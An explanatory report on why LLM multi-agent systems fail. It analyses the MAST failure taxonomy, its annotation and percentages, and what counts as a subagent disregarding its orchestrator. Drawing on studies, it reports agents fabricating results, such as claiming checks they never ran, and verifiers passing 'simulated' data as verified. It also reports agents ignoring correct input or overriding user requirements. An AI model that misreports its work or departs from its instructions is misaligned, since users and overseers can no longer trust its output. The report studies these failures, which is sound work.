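# When LLM agents disregard the agents that coordinate them: what the failure studies measured

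## What does it mean for an AI agent to disregard its coordinator?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (such as web search or a file editor), observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. A model that answers a single question without this loop is not an agent by their definition.

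A multi-agent system connects two or more agents so that one agent's actions can depend on what another has done. Such systems often fail, and since 2025 researchers have been reading the records of failed runs to find out why. Some of the causes they list, in which an agent ignores its task or overrides what another agent told it, look like disobedience. Whether they are disobedience, and whether they did any harm, depends on who gave the instruction and whether it was a good one.

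### How an orchestrator hands out work

An orchestrator, or coordinating agent, splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A subagent is an agent that receives its instructions from an orchestrator. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, where the main agent uses a special tool to start subagents. Each subagent gets its own prompt, a short list of permitted tools and a separate context window (the text the model can see when it produces its next step), and returns its results to the main agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that delegates generally do not see the full task.

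Suppose a programmer has changed the checkout page of an online shop and wants the change reviewed before it goes live. OpenAI's guide for developers uses a similar example. The orchestrator reads the change and starts three subagents, one to look for mistakes in the logic, one for security holes and one for missing tests. The subagents work at the same time and communicate only with the orchestrator, so the arrangement is a star with the orchestrator at the center. While it waits, the orchestrator can send a subagent more information or interrupt it. Once it has all three reports, it merges the duplicates, settles the contradictions and writes one review for the programmer.

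Information can also go missing when it passes through the orchestrator. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects another subagent's work, the orchestrator has to identify the connection and pass the finding on. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that critical details often get lost or summarised away after several such handoffs.

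Other arrangements are also common. In an assembly line, the agents work in a fixed order. *AdaptOrch* (2026) defines a version in which each agent receives the accumulated output of all those before it. A hierarchy adds layers to the star. In the standard form, described in *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), the orchestrator hands sub-tasks to manager agents, the managers hand pieces of them to workers, and the results return by the same route. A manager is therefore a subagent to the orchestrator and an orchestrator to its workers. In a peer discussion, nobody is in charge. A peer is another agent in the same system that can inform or advise but has no authority to instruct, and the peers exchange messages until they have an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring arrangements and finds that production systems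 typically combine two or three.

Only the star and the hierarchy have a coordinating agent that a subagent could disregard. An agent on an assembly line can ignore its predecessor's output, but that output is an input rather than an order. Orchestrators were also still unusual outside software development in mid-2026. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted for their 2026 report ran many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools.

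Researchers work from the trace, the full written record of one run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. A trace for the checkout review would hold the orchestrator's instructions, everything each subagent read and did, and the three reports. It shows whether an agent acted on a piece of text but not what the agent "wanted", so the word disregard here implies no intent. It means that an agent received an instruction or input and did not act on it, whatever the cause and whether or not this did harm.

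### Four things an agent can disregard

The subagent that looks for missing tests may receive text from four sources. The user's task specification is the programmer's request to review this change without editing the code. The system's human designer has given the subagent a role in a standing prompt, which might be to report gaps in the tests and never approve a change itself. The orchestrator has added an instruction for this run, such as to start with the function that computes discounts. If the system lets subagents exchange notes, a peer may also offer advice. For example, the security agent might report that it has already checked the discount function and found no problems.

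An orchestrator's instructions to its subagents carry more authority than what the subagents send back, and the companies that train the models have written rules about this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats a Claude orchestrator as an operator (a business that builds on the model) or user for its subagents. Its instructions therefore get the trust that an operator's or user's would. What the subagents send back counts as information, even when it is phrased as a command, and Claude need not follow the instructions of agents that have no authority over it. An orchestrator that reads a subagent's recommendation and decides against it is therefore not being disobedient. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is built around the Chain of Command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

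An agent's role can come from the system's designers rather than from a coordinating agent. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two early systems that write software, have agents play the staff of a small company. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), both keep the agents in line through standard operating procedures, which are workflows the designers fixed in advance. An agent in ChatDev that steps outside its role has therefore broken a designer's rule, but it may not have ignored any coordinating agent.

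Studies often merge four kinds of failure: disobeying the task, disobeying the role, ignoring another agent's input, and disregarding a coordinator's instruction. Even *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which separates the first three, has no category for the fourth. A high figure for "disobedience" can therefore come mostly from runs in which the finished product missed something the user had asked for, and those runs are little evidence of how subagents treat their coordinators.

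### Right or wrong, followed or departed

An orchestrator is also a language model, and some of its instructions are wrong. Researchers who study how people use automated systems have dealt with the same problem for decades. People can rely on a machine too much, or fail to use it when it would help. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies both hazards to LLM agents that work with imperfect partners. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance in people, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Any case can therefore be classified by whether the instruction or input was right and whether the agent followed it.

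| | The agent followed it | The agent departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| **It was right** | Correct | Error: excess independence |
| **It was wrong** | Error: excess deference | Correct |

An agent shows excess independence when it departs from a correct instruction or input that would have served the task better if followed. It shows excess deference when it follows an incorrect one despite having the evidence to question it.

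The checkout review can provide an example for each of the four cells. The orchestrator tells the subagent that checks the logic, "Prices in the database already include sales tax, so the checkout should add none." The programmer's new code adds no sales tax.

Suppose first that the prices do include tax. A subagent that follows the instruction is right to pass the code. It shows excess independence if it instead reports a missing tax, perhaps because most shops in its training data add tax at the checkout. If the programmer believes the report and changes the code to add tax, customers pay tax twice.

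Now suppose the orchestrator is wrong, and the subagent has opened the price file, where a comment at the top says prices exclude tax. If the subagent follows its instruction, it shows excess deference: it passes the code, and the shop starts selling without charging tax. A subagent that departs from the instruction reports the missing tax, quotes the comment and leaves the orchestrator to resolve the conflict, as it should.

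The two departures look much alike in the trace. In both, the orchestrator stated that tax was included and the subagent reported that it was missing. An annotator looking for disobedience would mark both. Someone has to check the database to tell them apart.

Some cases don't fit the table well. If the price file had carried no comment, and nothing else available to the subagent had revealed the mistake, following the wrong instruction would still have spoiled the review, but the orchestrator would have been at fault and "excess deference" would be the wrong label. Vague instructions are also hard to classify. Reid and colleagues list as a risk the gap between an instruction's intended meaning and the agent's interpretation of it at the time. A subagent told to "check the tax handling" might check the rates but not whether tax applies, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether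 it had followed the instruction.

Design failures do not belong in the table, because they are caused by the workflow, the prompts or lost context, without any agent choosing whether to follow its instructions. The same 2026 report gives an example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent as a sentence of plain text, which is accurate but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with the usual values, those of an executive who travels from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. It acts on everything it receives, so making it more or less obedient would not help. The remedy is a form with a field for each detail, so that an empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask.

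### Why an adherence rate is not an error rate

The easiest thing to measure from traces is an adherence rate, the share of instructions that the agents followed. An error rate, in the sense of the table, is the share of instructions that ended in one of the two error cells. The two come apart quickly. Let *p* be the share of instructions that were right, *a* the share of right instructions that the agent followed, and *b* the share of wrong instructions that it followed although it had the evidence to question them (assume for simplicity that it always had). Then:

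adherence rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

error rate = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Following a wrong instruction raises both. Here are four invented systems, each with 100 instructions and an adherence rate of 80%:

| System | Right instructions | Wrong instructions | Right ones departed from | Wrong ones followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
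| C | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

System A is too independent, and stricter obedience would fix it. System B is perfect. System D is too obedient. It makes as many errors as A, and stricter obedience would make it worse. An observer who knew only the 80% figure could not tell these systems apart.

Knowing how many instructions were right limits how many of the agent's departures could have been correct. If 95 out of 100 instructions were right and the agent departed from 20, at least 15 of those departures were errors, because only 5 instructions were wrong. This information is not always enough to judge the agent. B and C had equally good orchestrators, yet one made no errors and the other made 40. A full assessment requires knowing whether each instruction was right and what the agent did in response.

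Researchers who study how people use AI advice have faced the same measurement problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Both are adherence rates, which describe how much people rely on advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it is harder to measure whether the reliance was appropriate, and that researchers often do so by looking at good and bad advice separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the person either switches or stays wrong. When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or switches to the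 wrong one. The share who switch in the first situation corresponds to *a* above, and the share who keep their answer in the second corresponds to 1 − *b*. The parallel is imperfect because these experiments record a person's own answer before the advice arrives, while a subagent usually starts from the instruction and has no earlier answer to compare.

The rate of ignoring correct advice and the rate of following bad advice have different denominators, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right to begin with. With 100 opportunities to gain and 1,000 answers that were right from the start, these rates would mean about 4 missed opportunities and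 17 cases of being misled.

Ding and colleagues apply this method to an orchestrator's decision whether to start subagents at all. They divided their 166 tasks beforehand into 89 where delegation was warranted and 77 where the main agent could manage efficiently alone. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 in which the main agent failed to delegate, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 in which it delegated anyway. Simply counting how often a model starts subagents would not have separated the two errors, but measuring them separately required someone to determine the right decision for every task.

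## How did the MAST study find and count failures?

Much of the later work on why multi-agent systems fail refers to a count of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) defines 14 failure modes, or kinds of failure, such as "step repetition". How much we can conclude from the percentages they report depends on how the researchers labeled the failures and what total they used to calculate the percentages.

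### Building the list

The researchers used grounded theory, a method from sociology that draws categories from the material instead of testing a prior hypothesis. Six annotators with experience of agent systems read about 150 traces, roughly 30 from each of five open-source frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours annotating. If the six divided the traces evenly, 20 hours allows about 50 minutes per trace.

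Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate software companies. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. These two come closest to the star layout, with an orchestrator at the center. AG2 is a general toolkit for connecting agents, and the researchers ran it on school mathematics problems. They gave each framework tasks of the kind it was built for and avoided artificially hard ones.

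The annotators split each trace into segments and gave each a short label for what happened in it. They compared every new label with the existing ones and kept notes on their reasons. Once further traces produced no new labels, they grouped the labels into failure modes and the modes into three categories.

### Do the annotators agree?

A list like this is of little use if two people apply it differently. Three annotators therefore labelled the same traces independently, in three rounds of five traces each, and recorded for every failure mode whether it was present. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

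κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgments on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a failure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators make the same 100 yes-or-no judgments, and each marks 20 failures. If they placed their marks at random, they would agree on about 68 judgments, with both marking a failure on about 4 and neither marking one on about 64. If they agree on 96, that is 28 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 28/32, or about 0.88.

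Agreement between the annotators was low in the first round, with a kappa of 0.24. They then rewrote definitions and split, merged, added or dropped some failure modes until they agreed about all five traces. Kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on the last five. The study's reported kappa of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds.

The 0.88 agreement score comes from ten traces labeled by three people who had worked out the definitions together. They spent about ten hours in total resolving disagreements. A newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less often. The discussions also seem to have changed the list of failure modes a good deal. A diagram in the first version of the paper, by Cemri and colleagues, still shows what looks like an earlier draft with 15 modes, including "disruptive backtracking" and "inefficient sequential execution", which are missing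 from the final 14.

### Handing the labelling to a model

Labeling thousands of traces by hand is too slow, so the researchers used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained the failure modes and their definitions. The researchers tested it with and without worked examples of each mode and compared its labels with the experts'.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
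| o1 without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| o1 with examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is the least informative column because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so an annotator that never marked anything would also score high. Recall is the share of failures the experts marked that o1 also found, and precision is the share of failures o1 marked that the experts had marked too. When given examples, o1 found 77 of every 100 failures that the experts marked, and it marked about 15 others that they had not.

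These errors nearly cancel in the total (92 labels where there should be 100), but they may not cancel within a single mode. In the latest version of the study, "ignored other agent's input" makes up 1.9% of all labels, or about 2 in 92, so two of the 15 false alarms would be enough to account for every label in that mode.

The test was also small. It used ten traces according to the first version's introduction, but according to the methods section it used the third round of human labelling, which had five. A further check was more encouraging. The researchers report a kappa of 0.79 on two frameworks they had not used to develop the list, Magentic-One and OpenManus, with benchmarks that were also new to the study.

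The final dataset has 1,642 traces from all seven frameworks. Most of the runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older open models such as Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so the counts describe models of 2024 and early 2025. *When Errors Become Narratives*, a 2026 study of failures in a working agent system, cites MAST's kappa of 0.88 alongside its "1,600+" traces, but the 0.88 measures how well people agreed with each other on a handful of traces. The relevant figure for most of the dataset is o1's 0.77. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* offers the labels for 1,242 traces, 400 fewer than the paper describes, which matters to anyone recomputing the results.

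### The 14 failure modes

These are the modes with their shares in the October 2025 version by Cemri and colleagues. The definitions are shortened.

| Failure mode | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | | *44.2%* |
| Disobey task specification | The system violates a constraint or requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside the role it was given | 1.5% |
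| Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have completed | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | | *32.3%* |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
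| Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal of the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not share it | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent does not adequately consider what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| *Task verification* | | *23.5%* |
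| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip the check of the result, or check only part of it | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but fail to catch what is wrong | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100% (apart from rounding), because each is a share of all the labels that the annotators assigned. It is easy to misread them as probabilities. The 15.7% for step repetition does not mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs. A run can have several failure modes at once, and if an annotator marks each mode at most once per run, then:

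share of runs with a mode = share of labels × average number of modes per run

Every percentage in the first version matches a whole number out of 382. The 15.2% for "disobey task specification", for example, is 58 out of 382. The researchers must therefore have assigned 382 labels to their 151 traces, about 2.5 per trace. Step repetition had 11.5% of the labels, or 44, which means it appeared in 29% of the traces, about two and a half times the published share.

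Nor does a label show that the failure mattered. Cemri and colleagues report that the same modes also turn up in runs that succeeded.

### Three versions, three sets of shares

Cemri and colleagues released versions of the paper in March, April and October 2025, and the work appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writers who quote MAST do not all quote the same version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), from June 2026, still gives the category shares of April 2025. The versions differ most in some of the modes that concern communication between agents:

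| | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 151 | over 200 | 1,642 |
| Frameworks | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| System design issues | 37.2% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Disobey task specification | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
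| Fail to ask for clarification | 2.1% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The share of labels for "ignored other agent's input" fell from 4.7% to 0.2% within about five weeks and later rose to 1.9%. The March percentages fit a total of 382 labels and the April percentages fit 601. On that basis, the number of labels for ignored input fell from 18 to 1, while the number for "fail to ask for clarification" rose from 8 to 70. Adding traces cannot lower a count, so the researchers must have relabelled or replaced some of the old traces. They might also have added frameworks in which agents rarely ignore each other, which would lower the share.

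The more common modes vary less. Disobeying the task specification stays between 11% and 15%, and step repetition between 11% and 17%. It seems safe to conclude that both were common in these systems and that labels for ignored input were much rarer, but it is unclear whether those labels made up 0.2% or 5% of the total. The October figures are the best ones to quote because they have by far the largest sample, though a larger sample doesn't correct mistakes that o1 makes consistently.

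The name of the first category also changed, from "specification and system design failures" to "specification issues" and then to "system design issues", the name in the published abstract by Cemri and colleagues. The five modes in the category stayed the same. The researchers therefore classify disobeying the task as a fault of system design, and they argue that many of the failures stem from how a system is organised and not just from models that follow prompts poorly.

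### Failure rates of 41% to 86.7%

The study's failure rates for the frameworks are also widely quoted. A run counts as a failure if it did not achieve the task's objective, whatever the reason.

| Framework | Tasks | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Errands across several apps (Test-C) | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| HyperAgent | Bugs in real software projects (SWE-Bench Lite) | 74.7% | 74.7% |
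| ChatDev | Programs to write from scratch (ProgramDev) | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One | Questions for a general assistant (GAIA) | not included | 62.0% |
| MetaGPT | Programs to write from scratch (ProgramDev) | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| AG2 | School mathematics (GSM-Plus) in March, olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) in April | 15.2% | 41.0% |

The range of 41% to 86.7% comes from the April column. These rates can't be used to rank the frameworks, because the frameworks worked on different tasks, and Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The range also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. AG2 failed on 15.2% of school mathematics problems and 41% of olympiad problems, so the range would have started at 15.2% if the researchers had kept the easier set.

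Only ChatDev and MetaGPT share a benchmark, and even their comparison is unstable. MetaGPT failed less than half as often as ChatDev in March, but their failure rates were only 7 percentage points apart in April.

The rates also can't be used to determine how many failures the multi-agent arrangement itself causes, because the comparison of frameworks doesn't include a single agent using the same model on the same tasks. They don't measure how often agents disobeyed either, since a run can fail because the mathematics is too hard even when every agent follows its instructions.

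### What the labels leave out

Some failure modes look alike in a trace. Cemri and colleagues checked which modes occurred in the same runs and found correlations of up to 0.63, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two modes always appear together. Two modes can be correlated because one causes the other, or because an annotator who is unsure which label fits marks both. The study counts labels, so in either case it can count one underlying fault twice.

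All seven frameworks are open source, so the study has no data on closed commercial systems, including the coding products where orchestrators are most common.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that methods such as MAST work from the trace and do not explicitly account for the topology, meaning which agents can communicate with which. The label "ignored other agent's input", for example, does not record whether a subagent ignored its orchestrator or an orchestrator ignored a subagent's report.

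MAST is built on benchmark runs, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. *When Errors Become Narratives* studies a production system in which some failures set off no alarm and were discovered only hours or months later. A count based on benchmark traces is unlikely to include such failures.

### MAST on newer models

IBM and some of the original researchers carried out the most detailed later application of the 14 modes. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied them to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems. The models, all from 2025, were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two open models, Kimi K2 from China's Moonshot and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. In this study, recall measures how well the agent found the true causes of the fault.

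| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with loss of conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The strongest model failed least often and had fewer problems in the runs that did fail. The models differed especially widely in reasoning-action mismatch, which appeared in 31% of runs with Gemini, 94% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, and 92% of Kimi's failed runs. The agent often identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command.

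Sebin and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones, which is more informative than counting labels in failures alone. More than 90% of Kimi's successful runs contained step repetition, and Gemini repeated steps less in failed runs than in successful ones. Repetition can be sensible, as when an engineer checks the same reading again to see whether a service has recovered. Agents in successful runs also often disobeyed the task specification, departing from the required format or order of steps but still finding the cause. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across all the models, and for Gemini it increased by 52% in failed runs.

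In that last result, the label "incorrect verification" partly restates that the run failed, because if an agent checks a wrong answer and accepts it, the check was incorrect almost by definition. The article also describes incorrect verification and reasoning-action mismatch as fatal, but later lists both among the flaws from which a system can recover.

A larger difficulty is that the ITBench runs came from a single agent working with tools, so "Ignored other agent's input" has no clear meaning for them. The results are good evidence about repetition, stopping and checking in newer models, but almost no evidence about whether subagents disregard an orchestrator.

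*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to the same kind of agent on the same benchmark and describes plan abandonment, repeated tool calls and syntax errors as frequent. An appendix gives overall shares for the 14 failure modes, and these exactly match the original study's October 2025 figures. Two separate sets of runs are unlikely to agree to the decimal, so the appendix appears to reprint the old figures rather than report a replication.

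*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that a general list of failure codes, such as MAST's, cannot reflect a particular system's tools, roles and subject matter. It introduces AdaMAST, which generates a separate set of codes for each system from that system's own traces, without human annotators. MAST still remained a strong baseline in the experiments. Tailored codes also make systems harder to compare, because two systems may no longer share a definition of ignoring another agent.

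## Which of the counted failures are cases of disregard?

MAST has no failure mode for disregarding an orchestrator, so its figures can give only a range for how common such failures are. Four of its 14 modes describe an agent departing from something it was told. The mode closest to disregard of another agent accounts for 1.9% of all labels, and all four together account for 22.6%. This sorting is this report's interpretation of the definitions, and Cemri and colleagues group the modes differently.

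| Failure mode | Share of labels | Running total | Departure from | What counting it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | 1.9% | Another agent's message | The message was right |
| Disobey role specification | 1.5% | 3.4% | The designer's prompt | The role ruled out what the agent did |
| Disobey task specification | 11.8% | 15.2% | The user's request | The agent knew the requirement and could meet it |
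| Task derailment | 7.4% | 22.6% | The goal of the task | The agent had received the right goal |

Most of the remaining modes describe something other than disregard. Loss of conversation history and conversation reset (5.0% together) are design failures, because the agent no longer has the text it was supposed to follow. In a reasoning-action mismatch (13.2%), an agent departs only from its own reasoning. An agent that fails to ask for clarification (6.8%) may be following a vague instruction as well as it can. Repeated steps and missed stopping points could involve disregard if someone had told the agent to move on, but the labels don't record whether anyone had.

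Even the 1.9% may include agents that were right to ignore bad advice, rather than too independent. Annotators can label these cases as ignored input because, under the definition, ignoring the input only has to "potentially" lead to worse decisions.

### Ignoring a peer's correct answer

The published example of ignored input comes from a system outside the dataset's seven frameworks, in which agents solve school mathematics problems and review each other's solutions. In the problem, a painter has painted five of 12 rooms, and each room takes seven hours. The remaining seven rooms will take him 49 hours.

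The first agent worked out the 49 hours, then wrongly subtracted the 35 hours already spent on the finished rooms and answered 14. It next reviewed another agent's solution, which gave 49. It agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, but it also reported a calculation error and "corrected" it by making the same subtraction, which again gave 14. It rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10, and its final answer was still 14.

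This is excess independence, since the peer's answer was right and adopting it would have solved the problem. It isn't disobedience, because the other agent was only a peer. But the first agent never rejected the 49, and it may not have noticed that the answer it had just endorsed contradicted its own. Cemri and colleagues also label the case as incorrect verification. They print only part of the conversation and leave out the reviews of the first agent's solution. If a reviewer had approved the 14, keeping it would have been partly deference.

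### Breaking a role that nobody had spelled out

The main example of an agent disobeying its role is ChatDev's chief product officer (CPO), which discusses the planned program with the chief executive (CEO). In some runs the CPO ended the discussion without the CEO's agreement and before they had dealt with all the constraints.

The CPO's ending of the discussion looks more like a design failure than a subordinate overruling its boss. ChatDev allowed either agent in a discussion to end it by writing a set marker. The CEO's original prompt called it a leader and decision-maker but did not give it the sole right to end discussions. The authority to "terminate conversations when appropriate" appears only in the revised prompt, which Cemri and colleagues wrote as a remedy. An annotator could fairly argue that the title of chief executive implies that right, but no written rule reserved it for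 the CEO at the time.

HyperAgent's Navigator, a subagent that finds relevant code for the orchestrating Planner, raises a different problem. In three of the published examples, the Navigator works out a fix for a bug in its own reasoning and then sends the Planner a message without it. The labels differ each time:

| Bug in | Labels |
|---|---|
| Matplotlib, first case | Disobey role specification, step repetition, conversation reset |
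| Matplotlib, second case | Disobey role specification, information withholding |
| Pylint | Reasoning-action mismatch |

In the second Matplotlib case, the two labels conflict. The annotators note that the Navigator's job did not require it to think about solutions. If thinking of a fix took it outside its role, then reporting only the code kept its message within the role, yet the annotators also count leaving out the fix as a failure. The fault seems to lie in a division of labor that gave the Navigator no clear way to pass on something useful that nobody had requested. If the Planner had asked for suggestions, leaving out the fix would have been disregard of a coordinator's instruction.

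### Missing a requirement of the task

Adding disobeyed task specifications has the largest effect on the total, raising it from 3.4% to 15.2%. Cemri and colleagues illustrate this type of failure with a request to ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The resulting program chose its words from a fixed list. The quoted request didn't rule that out, so it is hard to say that any agent disregarded an instruction. The researchers then asked for a game without a fixed word bank, and ChatDev still produced a fixed list, along with new errors.

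The second attempt is disregard of the user. It is also excess independence if the program could have obtained its words another way, such as from an online dictionary. But the label describes the finished program and does not identify which agent departed from the request. ChatDev includes the user's request in each role's prompt, so the programmer should have seen the ban. However, one agent also directs another in each phase. If the directing agent proposed a word list and the programmer went along with it, the programmer showed excess deference to its coordinator, and the annotators would still have recorded a disobeyed task.

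The same label also covers unfinished work. MetaGPT's chess program contains movement rules only for pawns. For the other pieces, it has a placeholder comment to add more logic. The program fails to meet the request, but nothing in the trace suggests that an agent decided not to meet it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a rough idea of how often the label reflects a choice. They examined 95 failed runs from two datasets released in 2025 and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. Anthropic's Claude read the runs and assigned the MAST labels, and the researchers have no measure of how well its labels agree with those of human annotators.

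Claude marked 49 runs as disobeying the task specification. In 23 of them, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 15, an agent made something up, for example by reporting a check it never performed. In five, the error arose in coordination, typically when one agent handed another a garbled task. Only the 23 wrong decisions could plausibly be deliberate departures from instructions, and some were probably ordinary reasoning mistakes.

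### Losing sight of the goal

Task derailment fits disregard the most loosely of the four modes. In one example, AG2 had to work out how much a man spent on goats and cows at a market. It found the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted $5,500. This counts as disregard because the agent had the question and did not answer it, but it seems more like losing track of the question than overriding it.

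Wang and colleagues found 15 runs with task derailment. In nine of them, the error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the team worked on the task it received. The subagents in those nine runs did not disregard the manager, though the manager might have disregarded the user.

These proportions can be used to correct the upper end of the range. If 23 of every 49 disobeyed specifications were choices, that mode's share would fall from 11.8% to 5.5%. If nine of every 15 derailments came from bad handoffs, the share for derailments would fall from 7.4% to 3.0%. The total for all four modes would then be about 12% instead of 22.6%. The correction is rough because the two studies covered different mixes of systems and no human has checked Claude's labels.

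### Wrongly obeying another agent has no label

None of MAST's 14 definitions describes an agent that follows another agent's wrong instruction or accepts its wrong claim. MAST therefore cannot measure such excess deference, and the table does not show that it is rare.

In the second Matplotlib case, HyperAgent's Executor, the subagent that runs tests, sent the Planner some output with the remark that it "is just an example". The Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. The Planner accepted the result despite having evidence to question it, which is excess deference by an orchestrator to its subagent. One could also call this excess independence, because the Planner ignored the Executor's warning. The published labels, disobeyed role and information withholding, both concern the Navigator, so the Planner's mistake has no label.

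Other cases of excess deference are probably counted as verification failures. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs, and in all of them a verifier approved something wrong. The underlying error was a fabrication in 16 runs, a wrong decision in another 16 and a corrupted handoff in six. In one run, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. That verifier had evidence against the claim, but others may not have. The two verification modes make up 17.3% of MAST's labels, and excess deference could account for anywhere from almost none to much of that share.

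In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a case of deference that they could assign only to MAST's broad category of failures between agents, not to a specific mode. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 forecast events in five different arrangements. On one question about the price of oil, the three arrangements without repeated discussion produced forecasts of 55%, 58% and 85%. Agents that debated the question settled on 12%, and the event happened. The researchers attribute the low forecast to pressure to agree, which they say suppressed a correct minority view.

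*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in multi-agent systems, adds a category for error propagation, which applies whenever an earlier action on the same puzzle failed. This captures damage that spreads from one agent to the next, but the category applies whether or not the later agent could have noticed the error. It therefore mixes excess deference with cases in which the agent had no way of knowing.

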